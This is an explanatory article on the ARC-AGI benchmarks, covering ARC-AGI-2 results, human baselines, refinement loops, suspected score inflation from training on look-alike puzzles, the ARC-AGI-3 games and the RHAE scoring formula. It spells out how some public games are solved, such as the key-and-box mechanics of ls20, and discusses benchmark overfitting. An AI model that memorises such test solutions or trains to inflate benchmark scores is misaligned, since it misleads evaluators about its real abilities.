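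ARC-AGI-1 was not saturated in the strict sense until 2026, when leading models reached the top of the scale. The commercial models that ARC Prize tested in mid-2025 scored between 0% and 60.8%, and ARC Prize still recommended the benchmark for comparing systems and their costs. But after the preview, there was little doubt that models would reach the top, and the main uncertainty was how much it would cost. That is much less interesting to learn from a test that Chollet had designed to reveal a missing ability.

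### Small models trained from scratch

ARC-AGI-1 is still useful for measuring how much a system can learn from very little data. Researchers who train a small model from scratch know exactly what is in its training data, which nobody outside the companies knows for commercial models. Testing these small models is closer to Chollet's original idea than a leaderboard of commercial models, because the priors and experience in his formula are at least roughly known.

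*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (2026) describes a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that its developer trained in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, using only ARC puzzles and closely related ones. The paper reports a score of 44% on the public evaluation puzzles for 67 cents, including training. When the developer made the model read each grid as a single line of cells, the score fell to 24%. This supports the old complaint that language models did badly on ARC partly because of how they read grids.

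The model that scored 44% also had the advantage of training on the examples of all the test puzzles at once, though not on their answers. It scored 20% when it had to learn each puzzle separately, as a person would encounter it. Liao and Gu had already tried that harder condition with a method that has no prior training and treats each puzzle as a data compression problem.

Other researchers work on networks that revise their answers many times. The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which scored about 45% with 7 million weights. The developer of the 67-cent model objects that this count leaves out more than 100 million other weights that store information about individual puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% for a modified version.

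Such scores are hard to compare because they depend heavily on how much training each model gets. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, trained TRM and VARC, a rival that treats grids as images, with 20 combinations of training budgets each. Increasing the practice examples per test puzzle from about 15,000 to about 300,000 raised the score in every comparison but used more than ten times as much computing.

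With equal budgets and no outside data, VARC's best score was 40.0% and TRM's was 37.5%. VARC's published score was 54.5% and TRM's was 44.6%, but VARC had trained on hundreds of thousands of generated examples, and TRM's main training had included the test puzzles' examples. Most of VARC's published lead therefore probably came from its extra data, although Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each combination only once. Without any training before the test, VARC scored 35.5% and TRM scored 19.6%.

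## 2025 to early 2026: ARC-AGI-2 and the systems that solved it

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark, on 24 March 2025, after the o3 preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. Chollet and his colleagues had started work on it in late 2021, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-2*. The new version keeps the coloured grids and example pairs of the first, so researchers could keep using their software, but its rules are longer and harder to find by trial and error. No system scored above 5% at release, and thirteen months later a commercial model reached 85%.

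### Rules in combination

Brute-force search worked on ARC-AGI-1 because most of its rules were short. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that most puzzles take one or two reasoning steps. ARC-AGI-2's evaluation sets leave out every puzzle that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved (ARC Prize, 2025). The designers also wrote new puzzles that combine rules.

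Some of these puzzles apply several rules at once. In one, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits each one into the hole of the same shape. Others repeat a rule so that every step depends on the one before, as when the position of one object determines where the next one goes. In some puzzles the rule varies with context. In one, the solver pulls out shapes and stacks them on the left or right, depending on the colour of the outline. Others contain their own code. In one, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and the solver gives each shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

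Wind's winning 2020 program helps explain why such puzzles are hard to solve by search. There were already about 400 million possible chains of four of its functions, and a rule that needed eight would have 400 million times as many. Puzzles that depend on context are also a problem, because a plain chain of functions has no "if" step. When a puzzle defines its own symbols, programmers can't write the right function in advance.

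Wind's program scored 17% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2. Every other system's score also fell. The ARChitects' 2024 entry went from 56% to 2.5%, and the commercial release of OpenAI's o3 went from 53% to 3% at its medium setting. Chollet and his colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, so the early results show that the new puzzles were hard for every method but reveal little about brute force in particular.

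The designers also tried to make the public and hidden sets equally difficult, which they had not managed in ARC-AGI-1. They measured how many people solved each puzzle and divided the puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private sets. They also removed overlap between puzzles, counting two as overlapping if one program would probably have solved both.

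Sets that are equally hard for people may still differ in difficulty for machines. Newly written puzzles went mainly into the hidden sets, while puzzles that were already public stayed public, so a model trained on the older puzzles could score higher on the public set for that reason alone.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize lists its human panel at 100% on ARC-AGI-2. That number describes the puzzles, and no person earned it as a score.

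Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people took part in 90-minute test sessions. They received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each puzzle they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. Many of those inputs were not included in the final benchmark. Experience with technology, mathematics or puzzles made no clear difference to how well people did.

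A puzzle passed if at least two people solved it within their first two attempts. About a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one test input, and for those, solving one input was enough. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle that made it into the benchmark. A puzzle that two people solved and eight failed therefore counts towards the 100% as much as one that everybody solved. The 98% that ARC Prize lists for people on ARC-AGI-1 is instead the score of one person who took the whole private test.

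The averages are much lower. After the selection, people solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted, or 75% if each puzzle counts equally. The launch announcement gives 60% for the average participant. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a commentary on the benchmark, estimates 53% or lower for the semi-private set. It takes the number of people who solved each of those puzzles, about 4.8 as read off a chart, and divides it by the nine or ten who tried a typical one. This estimate is rough, but it covers the set on which ARC Prize tests commercial models, whereas the 75% probably includes many easy training puzzles.

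All these averages may understate what people can do. The commentary points out that someone who has 90 minutes and is paid $5 per solution earns most by quickly skipping hard puzzles. The study also counted any view of a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who briefly viewed a puzzle and skipped it was recorded as failing it.

The same author suspected that some puzzles have several equally good answers. ARC Prize concedes that a few are deliberately ambiguous, which is one reason it allows two attempts. If many puzzles were ambiguous, even a perfect solver would lose points by chance, and the author predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, so unless the hidden answers had leaked, at most a small share of the semi-private puzzles can depend on luck.

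Estimates of the time people need also differ. The ARC Prize Foundation put the average at about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with about 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The earlier paper gives a mean of 162 seconds and a median of 132 for puzzles that people solved. By these estimates, ARC-AGI-2 puzzles took people five to ten times as long as ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

### From noise to 85%

In March 2025, language models without a reasoning phase scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize had also estimated the o3 preview's scores using the puzzles carried over from ARC-AGI-1. It expected about 4% from the cheaper setting, which had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and thought the more expensive one might reach 15% to 20% at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle.

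The annual Kaggle competition moved to ARC-AGI-2 two days after the launch, with $700,000 for the first team to reach 85%. Each entry had twelve hours on four graphics processors to solve 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes each. The competition drew 1,455 teams and closed on 3 November 2025. NVARC, a team of two Nvidia researchers, won with 24.03% on the private set at about $0.20 per puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%. According to Nvidia, the winners fine-tuned a small language model with four billion weights, generated a large number of practice puzzles for it, and used test-time training, as the ARChitects had in 2024.

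Nobody won the $700,000 that year. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the 2026 contest is the last official one on Kaggle to use ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Faisal reported that Yi-Chia Chen won it with a score of 91.25%.

Commercial models had no such hardware limits and improved faster. The table lists the best-known results on hidden puzzles, all from the semi-private set except NVARC's.

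| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | $0.29 |
| Summer 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | about 16% | $2 to $4 |
| November 2025 | NVARC (Kaggle winner) | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31% | $0.81 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |
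| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 85.0% | $1.87 |

The figures for Grok 4 come from The Decoder, a news site. Deep Think is a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for much longer. A preview of it had scored 45.1% in November 2025, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), so its score rose by almost 40 points within months.

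GPT-5.5 was the first to reach the 85% threshold, scoring exactly 85%. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, dates its own results for the model to 23 April. By 9 June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2% on ARC Prize's list, and by 9 July GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5%. Two startups, Confluence Lab and Imbue, had claimed even higher scores, which IntuitionLabs lists as 97.9% and 95.1%, but ARC Prize had not verified them.

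The o3 preview's last 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 took about 172 times as much computing. On ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, the score rose from 16% with Grok 4 to 85% with GPT-5.5 in less than a year at about the same cost per puzzle, so most of the rise must have come from better models. ARC Prize's human panel cost $17 per puzzle, and the foundation thinks the true minimum for people is $2 to $5.

### How a refinement loop works

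The 54% result from Poetiq, a startup, came from software wrapped around a model that Google already sold. On its own, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%. Poetiq's software is an example of a refinement loop, a procedure that generates a solution, checks it and improves it repeatedly. For a grid puzzle it works roughly like this:

1. Ask a language model for several candidate rules, written as computer programs or as plain instructions.
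2. Apply each candidate to the example inputs and compare the results with the example outputs.
3. If a candidate gets every example right, apply it to the test input and submit the answer.
4. Otherwise, show the model its best candidates and their mistakes, ask for better versions and return to step 2.

Greenblatt's 2024 system ran this loop about once, with 5,000 programs and one round of corrections. In 2025, Jeremy Berman had a model improve rules written in English over many rounds. Eric Pang did the same with Python programs, and his system built up a library of useful functions as it went.

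A loop of this kind works because checking a rule is far easier than finding one. If a model writes the correct rule once in a hundred tries, the chance that at least one of 300 independent tries is correct is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Testing the rules against the puzzle's examples usually shows which one is right. Real tries aren't independent, since a model that misreads a puzzle tends to misread it the same way again. Step 4 is meant to help by showing the model where its rule failed.

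The check passes a false rule if it happens to fit all the examples, like the left-column rule in the four-cell puzzle. More rounds can't fix that, though a second attempt at the answer sometimes can. A loop also fails if the model never comes up with anything close to the right rule. ARC Prize likewise writes that the method still requires a model with enough knowledge of the subject.

Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points, but the extra rounds raised its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle. Later in December it reported 75% with GPT-5.2, before any test on the semi-private set. One observer quoted in The Decoder objected that the method is specific to ARC and may not transfer to real work. ARC Prize agreed that the loops it had seen were specialised, but expected more general ones to appear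 wherever a computer can check the answer.

ARC Prize also expected AI companies to build refinement into their own models, which had already happened to some extent. A reasoning model's intermediate steps often contain a guess, a check and a correction. In one passage that ARC Prize (2025) published, Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its solution breaks one of the puzzle's conditions and goes back to the boxes. GPT-5.2, released within days of Poetiq's verified result, scored within about a point of it at a sixteenth of the cost and without outside software. OpenAI has not published how GPT-5.2 works, so it is unknown how much of its score came from such refinement.

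Longer reasoning is not always useful. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), while Deep Think used 138,000.

### Training on look-alike puzzles

In its paper on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation describes a simple way to prepare a model for the benchmark without access to the hidden puzzles. A developer asks the model to invent and solve puzzles in the style of the public ones, then checks the solutions with a program. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the cycle with the improved model. Because the cycle is automatic, it can produce millions of puzzles.

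After enough rounds, the model has practised on puzzles similar to almost any the designers might write, so it needs much less new learning when given a hidden one. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally", but can't tell which.

The hidden sets prevent ordinary memorisation but not this. Chollet tried to prevent something similar in 2019 by making every puzzle by hand, but language models removed that protection because they can write new puzzles.

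NVARC won the 2025 competition largely by generating practice puzzles, and it published its work. It is unclear whether the big companies did the same on a far larger scale.

ARC-AGI-2's public and hidden puzzles are carefully matched in kind and difficulty. This lets researchers compare scores fairly, but it also means that training on imitations of the public puzzles prepares a model for the hidden ones. A model trained on millions of look-alikes should do equally well on both sets and easily stay within the 3-point gap that ARC Prize allows, so the usual check for a gap between the scores would not detect this training.

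### The colour code

ARC Prize offers one piece of direct evidence for its account. When it tests a language model, it sends each grid as rows of digits, and its instructions mention neither ARC nor colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the colours ARC's displays use for 3 and 6.

A coincidence is unlikely. A model that picked two different colours at random from ARC's ten would match both digits about once in 90 tries. The code also differs from the standard numbering for colours in computer terminals, a more obvious one to borrow, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. The model had almost certainly learned ARC's colour code in training and recognised the format from the digits alone.

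By late 2025 the public puzzles had been online for six years, along with many programs and papers that spell out the colour code. A model trained on a large part of the web would pick it up even if nobody at Google had thought about ARC. Nothing in the quotation suggests that Deep Think had practised on generated puzzles or seen hidden ones, and knowing that 3 is green isn't enough to solve a puzzle. ARC Prize admits that it can't measure how much this kind of overfitting helps.

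*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports a small experiment that replaced the ten digits in the public evaluation puzzles with arbitrary symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Accuracy fell substantially on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and the paper concludes that models such as GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the digits.

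The result supports ARC Prize's suspicion, but it has other possible explanations. Models have far more practice with tables of numbers than with tables of punctuation, whether or not they have seen ARC. Digits also come in order, which may help a model keep track of them. The researchers describe the experiment as preliminary. It used public puzzles, which models may have seen, so it can't show how far scores on hidden puzzles would fall.

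### What would show that the scores were inflated

If hidden puzzles had leaked, a model's score would overstate how well it solves new grid puzzles. In that case, its score would drop on fresh puzzles of the same kind.

If ARC Prize's account of look-alike training is right, the model really would be good at new grid puzzles, and fresh ones of the same kind would confirm its score. But it would be a mistake to take that score as a sign that the model learns unfamiliar things quickly. To show this, researchers would need to test both models and people on the old kind of puzzle and on a new kind that no public example prepares a model for. If people did equally well on both kinds while models did much worse on the new one, the models' drop in score would be a fair estimate of the inflation.

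Unlike outsiders, the companies know what is in their training data, so a company could settle the matter more directly by training two versions of a model, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and publishing both scores.

*PotARCin* tests whether a model that gives the right grid also understands the rule. At low reasoning settings, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right output on public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 84% to 89% of the time. They passed all five tests of the same rule, which include stating it and applying it in reverse, only 38% to 58% of the time.

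Much of this large drop is arithmetic, since a solver that passes each of five tests 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, passes all five only 33% of the time. The clearest sign of a gap in understanding is the narrower difference between the 88% of puzzles for which Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid and the 67% for which it correctly defined the rule.

By March 2026, the best systems scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-2 but below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a very different test made up of games. This gap fits ARC Prize's account, but the games also require exploration and memory, which the puzzles never tested, so much of the gap may have nothing to do with training on look-alike puzzles.

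## 2025 to March 2026: from puzzles to games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small games, the first major change of format since 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation began work on it in early 2025, well before it saw signs that models had trained on look-alike puzzles. It originally chose games because puzzles cover too little of what people do when they learn.

### What a game can test

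In a grid puzzle, the solver has all the information from the start, because the designer has already chosen the examples. The goal is also always to produce the missing grid. Outside of tests, people usually have to find out for themselves how things work and what to aim for.

The ARC Prize Foundation built the games to test four abilities. Exploration means choosing actions that reveal information. Modelling means turning what happens on the screen into rules that predict what will happen next. Goal-setting means working out what counts as winning. Planning and execution mean finding a series of moves that wins and changing course when something unexpected happens. The puzzles tested modelling but barely tested the other three.

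Games also let testers measure experience, a term in Chollet's 2019 formula that the puzzles could only hold constant. Players gather their own experience one action at a time, so testers can compare how many actions people and machines need. This count leaves out thinking, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without penalty.

Researchers had tested AI on video games for years, especially old Atari games. The foundation objected that these systems memorised the screens, relied on knowledge developers had built in, and were never given a hidden test. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025), which Chollet co-wrote, adds that the usual game benchmarks mostly measure how well a system plays rather than how efficiently it works out the rules of a new game.

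Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, put the case more strongly in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, saying that static benchmarks "cannot capture interactive intelligence". His claim is persuasive about what the puzzles leave out, but the old objection that ARC is too narrow also applies to the games.

### The screen and the controls

At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. If the last action set something in motion, the game sends several grids in a row, like frames of an animation. The player then takes one action. The controls are five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell, and each game uses only some of them. A game with four arrow keys offers four choices per turn, whereas a click game offers 4,096.

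Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The foundation wanted the games to be hard to understand but easy to control.

Every game has at least six levels, which the player has to finish in order. The first is deliberately easy, and someone pressing keys at random will sometimes finish it. Later levels add new rules to the old ones. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". They are identified by four-character codes because the names the developers use might give away the rules.

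The player gets almost no guidance. The foundation's prompt to a model begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It then explains how to send a move and states that the model's reply will carry over to the next turn. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, human testers received the same information and the same list of available actions as the models.

### The first levels of ls20

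The public game ls20 shows how much a player has to work out. The opening screen has a maze with a small two-coloured square in it, a white plus sign, a box containing a figure, a second figure in the lower left corner of the screen, and a coloured bar.

The natural first step is to press an arrow key. The square moves one tile and the bar gets shorter, so the square is probably the player and the bar probably shows how many moves are left. For an opening screen with the same elements, the software described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists both guesses, with 80% and 75% confidence, and suggests testing them with a single key press. People make such guesses without noticing, but Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* that 80% of the code in programs written to play ls20 and another game went into interpreting the screen.

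When the square steps on the white plus, the figure in the corner turns. On level 1, one turn makes it match the figure in the box, and white frames light up around both. The square can then enter the box, which ends the level. The corner figure works as a key, and the box opens only if the two figures match.

A player who got through level 1 by luck will struggle on level 2. The key now needs three turns, and no frames appear when it fits. Each move also uses up twice as much of the bar, and the player loses a life when the bar runs out, though two new tiles refill it. Level 3 adds strips that throw the player to the next wall and a tile that changes the key's colour. Level 4 adds a tile that changes the key's shape. By level 7, fog hides everything more than twenty cells away.

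*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) compared human recordings of ls20 with plays by a compressed version of the language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In 9 of 18 human recordings, the player turned the key a second time on level 1 before going to the box, usually by stepping off the plus and straight back on. The key then no longer matched the box, but the player had seen that the plus turns the key every time.

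In one of its plays, the model wrongly concluded that it had collected the plus, like a coin in an arcade game. It still finished the level by walking to the box, because its theory predicted the same result as the right one, and it corrected the mistake only later. In two other plays, the model mistook the match for the goal, and turned the key five times in one play and nine in the other. On level 3, all seven people whose moves could be replayed stepped on the colour tile before the turning tile. In three of its four plays, the model first went to the box with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life.

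The comparison flatters people somewhat, because the 18 recordings include only completed games. In the foundation's own tests, 6 of 13 people finished ls20.

### The 2025 preview

In July 2025, ARC Prize released three games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) as a preview and kept three more hidden for a 30-day contest. In ft09, small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it, according to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026). In vc33, the player moves volume between objects until the objects reach the required heights.

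Twelve teams entered, and ARC Prize tested eight of the entries on the hidden games. The table shows six of them, from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). The score compares an agent's moves on each level with those of human players.

| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Actions used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
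| Blind Squirrel | Maps the states of the game | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Maps the states of the game | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random moves guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random moves and a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |

The agents that completed the most levels used trial and error, without reasoning about the games. Dries Smit of the research company Tufa Labs built StochasticGoose in two weeks. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks without any effect before it learned where clicks did something. Blind Squirrel recorded the screens before and after each move, and dropped moves that changed nothing or led back to an earlier screen.

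This worked partly because the games were predictable. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) point out in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* that the same action in the same state always gave the same result, so a program never had to try it twice. Useless actions were also easy to spot. Smit explains in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026) that a click with no effect left the whole screen unchanged, including the bar that counted moves.

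Search agents were also much faster. The contest allowed up to 96,000 moves per game, but Fluxonian managed only about 4,000 because it called OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for every move. Speed can't be the whole explanation, however. When Rudakov and colleagues limited every method to 4,000 moves per game, their own agent, Explore It Till You Solve It, completed 10 levels of the hidden games, random play completed 6, and Fluxonian completed 5. Fluxonian's figure comes from a single run, so the one-level gap between it and random play means little, but its reasoning gave it no advantage in levels. GPT-4.1 answers without a reasoning phase, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of the time.

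The contest ranked agents by levels completed. Fluxonian would have come second under the efficiency score because it used far fewer moves. The search agents also got stuck as the rules accumulated. The agent built by Rudakov and colleagues typically needed 124 moves for the first level of ls20 and about 3,200 for the second, and it never finished the third, even with the full eight hours.

ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search". According to Smit, the released games close the loophole that StochasticGoose used, because the on-screen bar now moves even after an action that has no other effect. Wasted moves also lower the score sharply. Smit's team has since switched to a language model that writes and runs Python programs.

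### How the foundation made and checked 135 games

Kamradt told Push to Talk that the foundation had to hire eleven game developers. They started with Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it too slow to work with and switched to their own engine, written in Python.

Each game went through four stages. A developer wrote a half-page description for the team to criticise, then built a prototype for colleagues to play. People who had never seen the game then tried it. If they could beat it, the game was done; otherwise it went back to the developer. A developer usually worked on three or four games at once, because some ideas took much longer than others.

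To check that two games were different enough, the foundation asked whether one program could play both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. For example, if each game needs a 100-line program and a single program of 100 lines or fewer can play both, the games share too many rules. Like Chollet's 2019 formula, the test relies on program length, so its result depends on how short a program the developers can write.

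Automated tests checked whether games could be beaten by luck. Software first played each game at random for up to 50,000 moves. It then played for up to 1,000,000 moves, and a game passed only if the software beat no level after the first. Another run of 1,000,000 moves covered all levels and also checked for crashes and other faults.

The foundation also mapped the states a player could reach in each level to estimate how often random play would win, and set a limit of once in 10,000 tries. Random play has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of ls20, so the foundation evidently did not apply this limit to the easy opening levels.

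These checks protect against lucky guesses but not against the kind of search that won the preview, since StochasticGoose quickly stopped choosing moves blindly. The benchmark's main defense against such search is counting actions.

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people in San Francisco. About ten members of the public tried each game once. The foundation asked them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. A game qualified only if at least two people independently completed all its levels. The foundation excluded a few rushed sessions, which probably raised the success rate a little.

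As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% that ARC Prize lists for people means that people can beat every game, not that a typical player does. ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games total 145 wins in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones, whereas most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were public. The foundation gave the hidden games mostly different rules from the public ones, so that practising on imitations of the public games would help less. Its paper describes the public games as deliberately easier, which contradicts ARC Prize's description elsewhere but is consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score on them.

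### The launch scores

The foundation released the full benchmark on 25 March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) carried the headline "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%". The first column of scores below comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the second from the foundation's paper, revised in April.

| Model | Score in March | Score in April |
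|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok-4.20 (xAI) | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The figures differ because ARC Prize made the human standard easier to match on 14 April, the date given in its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*. That change can't lower a score, so GPT-5.4's two figures probably come from different runs or settings.

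In a six-level game, the first level is worth just under 5% of the score. A model would therefore get 0.4% if it matched people on the first level of one game in twelve and failed every other level.

The scores also depended on how the foundation ran the models. It used a minimal harness without tools and stopped a model that needed more than five times as many actions as a human on a level. Before the launch, a team at Duke University built a harness that let a model run Python code to search the record of its past moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35.

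The foundation took this as evidence that models could read the screen well enough and that hand-built strategies don't carry over to new games. The tr87 result supports the first point, but two games are weak evidence for the second. The same result also shows that Opus 4.6 could do better than a near-zero score when it had better access to its own history.

Kamradt defended the minimal harness by arguing that a truly general system would not need outside help. Anything a company builds into its public service counts as part of the model, because it has to work for all the company's customers. Lukas Donkers, the first developer hired for the games, gave Push to Talk a personal forecast that only a system from "a completely new paradigm" would saturate the benchmark. OpenAI's commercial models had saturated it by the end of the year, with the Provider Adapter harness.

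### Where the models went wrong

Newer models did no better at first. GPT-5.5, which had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2, scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of the two models on the public games to find out why they scored so low. ARC Prize staff wrote down a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They found three kinds of failure.

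Most often, a model saw what an action did but never worked out what the action was for. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never realized that it had to use the two together, and scored 0%.

Models also mistook the games for ones in their training data. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game with the key and the box, as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. As a result, it wasted actions testing rules that ls20 didn't have.

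The third kind of failure occurred after a model had completed a level using a wrong rule. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the mistaken rule that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. The same problem occurred with the "collected" plus in ls20, where a wrong rule persisted because the first level did not test it.

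The two models also differed in ways that can't be seen from their scores. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on one theory quickly and act on it, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, including correct ones, but rarely committed to any. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The evidence on GPT-5.5 is weaker. The model did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize used a separate mode that prompted it to explain itself. The official score does not come from those runs. ARC Prize also does not report how often each kind of failure occurred.

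Aioanei and colleagues found a similar pattern in their smaller model. They had AI agents classify 109 plays that had stalled on a level, and the most common main cause was a wrong theory of the level, in 38 plays. These labels depend partly on judgement. When the agents reviewed 32 of the plays again without seeing the first labels, they judged that the model had properly tested its rule in 21, compared with 8 the first time.

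A failed replay also doesn't prove that a model can't finish a level. Aioanei and colleagues restored four failed plays to an earlier point and let the model continue ten times from each, without any help. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations. ARC Prize's examples are single plays, and some might have gone differently on another try.

Models may fail because they don't test their theories, so Aioanei and colleagues trained a model to test more. Among replies that stated a rule, the share in which the model checked the rule against the record rose from 18% to 82%. But on 30 games it had not trained on, the model completed 55 levels, down from 141 before the training. Its replies had also become more than three times as long, which left it less time to play, so the experiment can't show whether the checks themselves did any harm.

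## How a game is scored: actions, squares and the human baseline

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize combines the levels a system completes and the actions it uses into one percentage, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rules, which are a little more lenient than those used for the launch scores.

The idea of counting actions dates from the 2025 preview, when ARC Prize argued that players use actions both to learn the rules by exploring and to carry out a plan. Counting every move from a player's first contact with a game covers both.

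### What counts as an action

An action is any command that affects the state of the game, such as a key press or a click. A model's reasoning and tool calls don't count. Retries don't count either, because a failed request never reaches the game.

Restarting a level counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out, and returns the player only to the start of the current level. *Witness* (2026), a later set of puzzles that borrows the metric, also counts the moves in failed attempts. Under that rule, a player who makes 30 moves, loses, restarts and then wins in 12 has used 43 actions, including the restart.

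### From actions to a percentage

The calculation has three steps:

> level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15
>
> game score = sum of (level number × level score) ÷ sum of all level numbers
>
> RHAE = average of the game scores

An unfinished level scores zero but still counts in the second division. The example below has five levels, one fewer than the shortest real games have.

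| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.5 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 5.5 ÷ 15, or 36.7%. The AI finished four of the five levels and matched people on two of them, though the score alone doesn't show this.

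Finishing the last level slowly would hardly have helped.

| AI's actions on level 5 | Level score | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Not finished | 0 | 36.7% |
| 250 | 0.04 | 38.0% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 45.0% |
| 50 | 1 | 70.0% |
| 46 or fewer | 1.15 | 75.0% |

ARC Prize also limits each game score to the completed levels' share of the total weight, so, as *Witness* explains, a fast level can make up for a slow one but not for an unsolved one. An AI that completes only the first four levels can't score more than 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%, even if it earns 1.15 on all of them.

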